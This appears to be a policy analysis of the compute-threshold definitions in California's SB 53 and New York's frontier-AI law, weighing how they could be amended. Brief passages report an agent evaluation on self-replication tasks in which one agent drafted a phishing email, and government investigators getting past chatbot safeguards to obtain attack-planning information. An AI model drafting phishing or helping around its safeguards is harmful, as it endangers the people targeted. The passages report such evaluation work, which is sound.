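None of the studies discussed here shows a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations reaching a dangerous capability through scaffolding alone. Most of them measure performance on puzzles, programming or office work, and a high score on those tasks doesn't establish that a system could cause a catastrophe.

In one of two 2023 experiments described by Davidson and colleagues, Boiko and co-authors connected copies of GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals, a code interpreter and a liquid-handling robot. Given a short request such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", the system could look up a procedure and write instructions for the equipment, and it synthesised several substances. Training GPT-4 probably took about a fifth of the threshold compute, and without these tools it could not have run an experiment. But making ordinary chemicals in a laboratory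 is a long way from making a weapon, and Davidson and colleagues thought only that further improvements of this kind could become useful for weapons.

In the other experiment, Kinniment and co-authors tested four agents on tasks a system would need to do to copy itself and survive without human help. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files, but none could do the harder ones, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. One agent researched a person online and drafted a phishing email aimed at them, but made several critical mistakes.

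*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a larger recent study by Gringras that tested six frontier models in four configurations, with 62,808 observations. It found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. This finding is less relevant here because it concerns how safely models behave rather than what they can do if someone puts them to harmful use.

To show that better software can give a dangerous capability to a model below the compute threshold, researchers would need a model known to have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The model would have to fail a test of that capability on its own, then pass with the same weights and better software. Developers don't publish the training compute of most leading closed models. Open models are easier to study this way because anyone can check that the weights haven't changed, and their developers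 more often disclose enough to estimate the compute.

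## How the definitions can be changed, and the main proposals

Evidence that software alone can make a model below the threshold dangerous would give lawmakers a good reason to change the definitions. In both states, only the legislature can change them. Officials can study the definitions and recommend changes, and in New York they can also settle some details by rule, but they can't change the 10^26 threshold.

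### California's yearly review

Section 22757.14 of the California text on AGORA requires the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own computer projects, to recommend whether three definitions should change, and in what way: those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Legislature doesn't have to act on the recommendations.

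Changing the definitions would require an ordinary bill, passed by both chambers and signed by the governor. SB 53 took almost nine months, from 7 January to 29 September 2025. New California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to treat the bill as urgent. Even if legislators adopted the department's first recommendations promptly, the present definitions would probably stay in force until 2028.

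Besides early determination, simplicity and outside verification, the department must consider comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, as well as similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

On its consultation web page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions by 1 June 2026. The comment period is now over. The department also planned information sessions and reserved the right to publish the responses with their authors' names.

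The department could defend either raising or lowering the threshold. One reason to raise it is that the statute's stated aim is to define models "at the frontier", and the largest training runs keep using more compute. Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations in 2025. If the largest runs grew fourfold in the following year, they reached 2×10^27, twenty times the compute of a model trained with 10^26 operations.

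As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of dangerous ability, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. LawAI, a research institute, warned in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that better algorithms and distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete. Where to set the threshold depends on whether the law is meant to cover the biggest models or the dangerous ones, and SB 53's findings mention both aims.

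SB 1047 would have allowed faster changes. Under AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, and the bill's own figures would have applied until then. The bill also provided for yearly updates, which would have needed a board's approval, according to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. The agency could have lowered the threshold to 2×10^25 without a vote in the Legislature, but its power to set compute amounts wouldn't have let it count a search engine as training.

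Legislators removed the Attorney General's comparable power from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The removal made the definition more predictable for companies, but it also means the state cannot respond within months if a new technique makes the existing definition useless.

### What New York's office can do by rule

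New York gave its officials more power than California did. Section 1429 of the New York State Senate text lets the new office within the Department of Financial Services adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements. From 1 January 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the act.

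A rule still can't change the 10^26 figure, because an agency can't contradict the statute it implements. An agency also can't use a general power to make major policy choices that belong to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking restrictions for this reason. A state health council had imposed them after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on any. A rule that covered models trained with 3×10^25 operations would have an even weaker legal basis than the smoking restrictions, since the statute contains an explicit number.

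The office has more freedom where the act is vague. It could specify how developers should count the text a model generates during reinforcement learning, or what makes two companies a group "acting in concert". It could also confirm that "other material modifications" means changes to a model's weights. A rule that counted memory as a material modification would be easier to challenge, because the total measures the computing power used to train a model.

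The reporting power may be more useful. The office could require large frontier developers to disclose each model's training compute, which their transparency reports can currently omit. It could also require a notice when they add persistent memory to a released frontier model. Neither rule would extend the act to new companies, but the first would make the current threshold much easier to check. The office probably couldn't require the same information from a company with only smaller models, because section 1425 limits the act to frontier models.

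If the office proposes a rule on the definitions, the state's administrative procedure law generally requires it to publish the proposal and accept comments for 60 days, so a developer near the threshold should have some warning before a new interpretation takes effect.

### Pressure for new laws

California's next changes may come from outside the department's review. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out Newsom's November recommendations, which include state baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

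Standards for all AI companies, taken literally, would apply to the company with the 3×10^25-operation model. Legislators would then need a new definition of an AI company, or they might regulate a student who trains a tiny model on a laptop.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports two other proposals related to the existing law. One would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The other would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This disclosure wouldn't by itself show which models exceed 10^26 operations, because compute used to automate AI development is different from compute used to train a particular model.

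Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). OpenAI also wants SB 53 to require more monitoring of models during training and stronger cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. These changes would add duties for companies already covered without widening the definition.

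Illinois may add another version of the definition. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe its framework as similar to SB 53 and inspired by it. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls the state's SB 315 the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models. Neither description shows that Illinois copied California's definition, so a developer would need to check the Illinois wording separately.

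Federal policy has moved toward measuring capability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Mondaq, the government will use classified benchmarks of cybersecurity capability to decide which models qualify.

California's department may have to consider that approach as federal guidance, but a voluntary programme probably isn't the kind of law or regulation the department must align with. Even if Congress adopted the same test, its classified benchmarks would conflict with SB 53's aim of a definition that outsiders can verify.

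Congress could also override the state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would block state laws on AI development for three years. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the government's stated goal is a national framework that can replace the states' laws.

The White House issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025 (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but a federal law could make these definitions largely irrelevant without amending them, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

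Such a law might instead set its own safety requirements. In November 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, called on Congress to pass AI safety legislation quickly, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

### Six proposals and California's criteria

The next table compares six ways of changing the definitions. The last column returns to the company that trained a model with 3×10^25 operations and then added memory, a search engine and a code interpreter.

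| Proposal | Can a developer tell before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check? | Does it cover the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Only by estimating compute | Yes, at 2×10^25 |
| Count inference or apply correction factors | Rarely | No | Hardly | Depends on the factor |
| Adopt the EU's one-third rule for modifiers | Usually, if it knows the original model's compute | Fairly | Only by estimating compute | No |
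| Restore the derivative clause | Not for other companies' additions | No | Partly | No |
| Test capability | No, but it can before deployment | No | Yes, once the product is on sale | Yes, if the test includes the tools |
| Cover companies instead of models | Yes | Fairly | Mostly, for listed companies | Only if the company is large enough |

### A lower threshold or a correction factor

Heim and Koessler suggested leaving a safety margin for improvements after training. The size of the margin depends on the gain legislators expect. For a fivefold gain, dividing 10^26 by 5 would put the new threshold at 2×10^25. A twentyfold gain would put it at 5×10^24.

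This is the simplest way to cover the company in the example, and a developer could still predict before training whether a model would be covered. However, the law would cover many more models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it placed at or above 10^25 operations, but only two had estimates above 10^26.

The number of covered models will grow even if legislators do nothing. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 training operations by the start of 2027.

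The burden on small developers would be fairly light, because the full duties and the fines would still apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

A lower threshold would still miss some systems, because the gains vary so much. A threshold of 2×10^25 operations wouldn't cover a model trained with 10^25, even if tools with a gain of 20 made it perform like a model trained with 2×10^26. It would also cover a model trained with 3×10^25 that had no tools and was well behind the frontier.

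Legislators worried about the reductions in training compute that Pistillo and Villalobos identified could keep the 10^26 threshold but multiply a model's training compute by a correction factor to allow for later improvements. If every model gets the same factor, this is equivalent to lowering the threshold and is no more precise. For example, multiplying the total by 5 and comparing it with 10^26 gives the same answer as comparing the original total with 2×10^25.

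The factor would be useful only if it differed between systems, and then someone would have to choose it. The right factor for the company's tools might be 5 for programming but 1 for chemistry. A state could publish a list of factors for search engines, memory and so on, but a better scaffold could make it outdated within weeks.

Counting inference itself would have stranger results. In an earlier example, a model that processed a trillion tokens a day performed 10^26 operations in about four months. An identical model with a thirtieth of the customers would take ten years. The law would then cover the first model but not the second, although they could do the same things.

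The compute used per answer tracks capability more closely. The company's model used about 3×10^15 operations to try a problem once and 3×10^16 to try it ten times. A law could treat systems that use more than 10^16 operations per answer as more capable than their training compute suggests. But a customer could ask a system below that threshold the same question ten times and choose the best answer, so the rule would count only the repetition built into the product.

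### Rules for models built on other models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains another company's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. For models above the EU's 10^25 threshold, that is about 3.3×10^24 operations.

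If California and New York added this rule for finished models above 10^26 operations, someone who fine-tuned a 2×10^26-operation model would become a frontier developer only after using about 6.7×10^25 operations. People who fine-tune on a few chips would therefore not be covered. If A trained a model with 9×10^25 operations, B would become a frontier developer by adding more than 3×10^25, whereas at present B needs 10^26 of its own.

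This would narrow but not close the gap in which a frontier model has no frontier developer. In the original version of that case, B added 2×10^25 operations to A's 9×10^25, an increase of only 22 percent. If B instead added 30 percent to A's model and a third company added 30 percent to B's, the total would be about 1.5×10^26 operations, and none of the three companies would have duties.

The one-third rule would also leave Cursor's Composer 2.5 outside the law. By the estimate given earlier, Cursor added more than five times the base model's compute, but the total was only about 4×10^25 operations. Because the rule measures training compute, it would not affect a company that adds only memory and tools.

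Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, proposed a different compromise. California could count all the compute behind a model, whoever supplied it, but apply the term "frontier developer" only to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would include Google and Microsoft but exclude Airbnb, even if Airbnb fine-tuned one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for customer service and the total compute exceeded the threshold.

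This would close the gap whenever B is an AI company. But a small AI start-up that fine-tuned a frontier model for a weekend might also become a frontier developer, unless the law required a minimum amount of added training. B also might not know the model's total training compute. Curl points out, for example, that Alibaba didn't disclose the figure for Qwen.

For distillation, Curl suggests that the total may need to include the teacher's compute. Adding the teacher's 2×10^26 operations to the student model's 3×10^25 would give the student a total of 2.3×10^26. This is practical when one company trains both models. A developer that trains a student on a rival's model would have to guess the rival's total, and one that trains on public web pages might not know which models wrote some of the text. The law would need to specify how much a student must learn from a teacher before the teacher's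 compute counts toward the student's total.

Restoring SB 1047's derivative clause would settle whether adding memory or tools modifies a frontier model, but it wouldn't affect systems built on models trained with less than 10^26 operations. It would also cover nearly every product built on a frontier model.

A narrower amendment could keep much of the benefit. The law could define a "substantially modified version" to include tools, memory and other software that the developer itself supplies, if they materially increase one of the capabilities in its risk framework. A developer would then clearly owe a new transparency report if switching on memory greatly raised its model's cyberattack score. The department doesn't have to review that phrase, since it isn't one of the three listed definitions, but legislators could still define it.

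### Testing capability or regulating the company

A capability test would measure what legislators are worried about. It could cover the company in the example if evaluators tested the product with its tools switched on. The law would have to specify this, because the choice of software can matter as much as it did for GPT-6 Astra with its two kinds of memory.

A developer can't run such a test before training the model, but it can run one before deployment, and outsiders can repeat the test once the product is on sale. Capability may therefore be easier for outsiders to verify than compute, which they usually have to estimate.

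Outside tests can still be hard to interpret. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They needed less than 12 hours per platform to get around the safeguards and obtain information that could help someone plan an attack. But according to MeriTalk, the office agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, and that the results didn't support comparisons among the platforms. A test that decides whether a company has legal duties would need to be more reliable.

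California is already preparing for more independent testing. Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reported. Newsom's advisers suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

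Testing every model would be wasteful, so legislators could combine a capability test with two compute thresholds. They could exempt models below 10^25 operations and cover all models above 10^26. A developer with a model in between would test its finished product, and the law would cover the model if it reached a published level of capability. The company with the 3×10^25-operation model would have to run the test, while most small developers wouldn't.

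This seems the best way to reach powerful systems below the present threshold, if researchers can devise a test that gives consistent results. It also fits *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which the governor's experts called compute an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny" (quoted in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*).

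Legislators could instead regulate companies, regardless of which models they have. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, analysed a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to oversee "frontier AI companies", meaning those that do substantial AI research and development in California and meet certain criteria for scale.

Under this approach, it wouldn't matter whether a company improved its system through training or memory, and a large company couldn't escape the rules by starting with someone else's weights. A company also knows its own revenue and research spending before it trains anything. But the approach can miss a small company with a powerful system, since a laboratory with 50 employees and rich investors can rent as many chips as a much larger company. Open Legal Blog Archive quotes the California experts' warning that thresholds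 based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players".

### The case for keeping the present threshold

The same experts thought that training compute might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. It is cheap to apply, because a company that trained a model with 10^23 operations can see that it is far below the threshold without hiring evaluators or lawyers. Any test that accounts for later improvements has to be repeated when the system changes, and the small companies that SB 53 was meant to spare are the least able to afford this.

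*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, defends the law's limited approach but has reservations about its definition of a frontier model. It argues that disclosure and incident reports leave room for experiment and give lawmakers the information they need to improve the rules. There is also a political argument for a narrow law, since a wider definition would be no use if it stopped the bill from passing. CSIS found that modest state bills that followed existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

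Defenders of the threshold can also point out that large frontier developers already have continuing duties when they improve a model after release. And California and New York now use the same definition. New York's law copies California's wording instead of citing California's statute, so an amendment in one state wouldn't change the other's law. If only California lowered its threshold to 2×10^25 operations, the company in the example would be a frontier developer in California but not in New York.

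Critics can answer that continuing duties for frontier models don't cover a system that never qualified as one. A company could sell the 3×10^25-operation model with excellent tools for years without having to report to either state. The burden on small firms is also a weaker objection to widening SB 53 than it was to SB 1047, because SB 53 currently requires so little of small frontier developers.

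Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, but most of that evidence will come from models above the threshold. If a scaffolded model trained with 3×10^25 operations causes serious harm, its developer doesn't have to report it. Policymakers who wait for better evidence could therefore see few reported incidents and think the threshold works better than it does.

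California could reduce this problem without changing the definition of a frontier model by requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models. SB 53 now only encourages them to do so. The change would still leave out companies that have only smaller models, but it would provide some evidence about models below the threshold. The department will probably have to write its first recommendations without even the official summary of incidents involving frontier models. The recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start producing those summaries until the same day.
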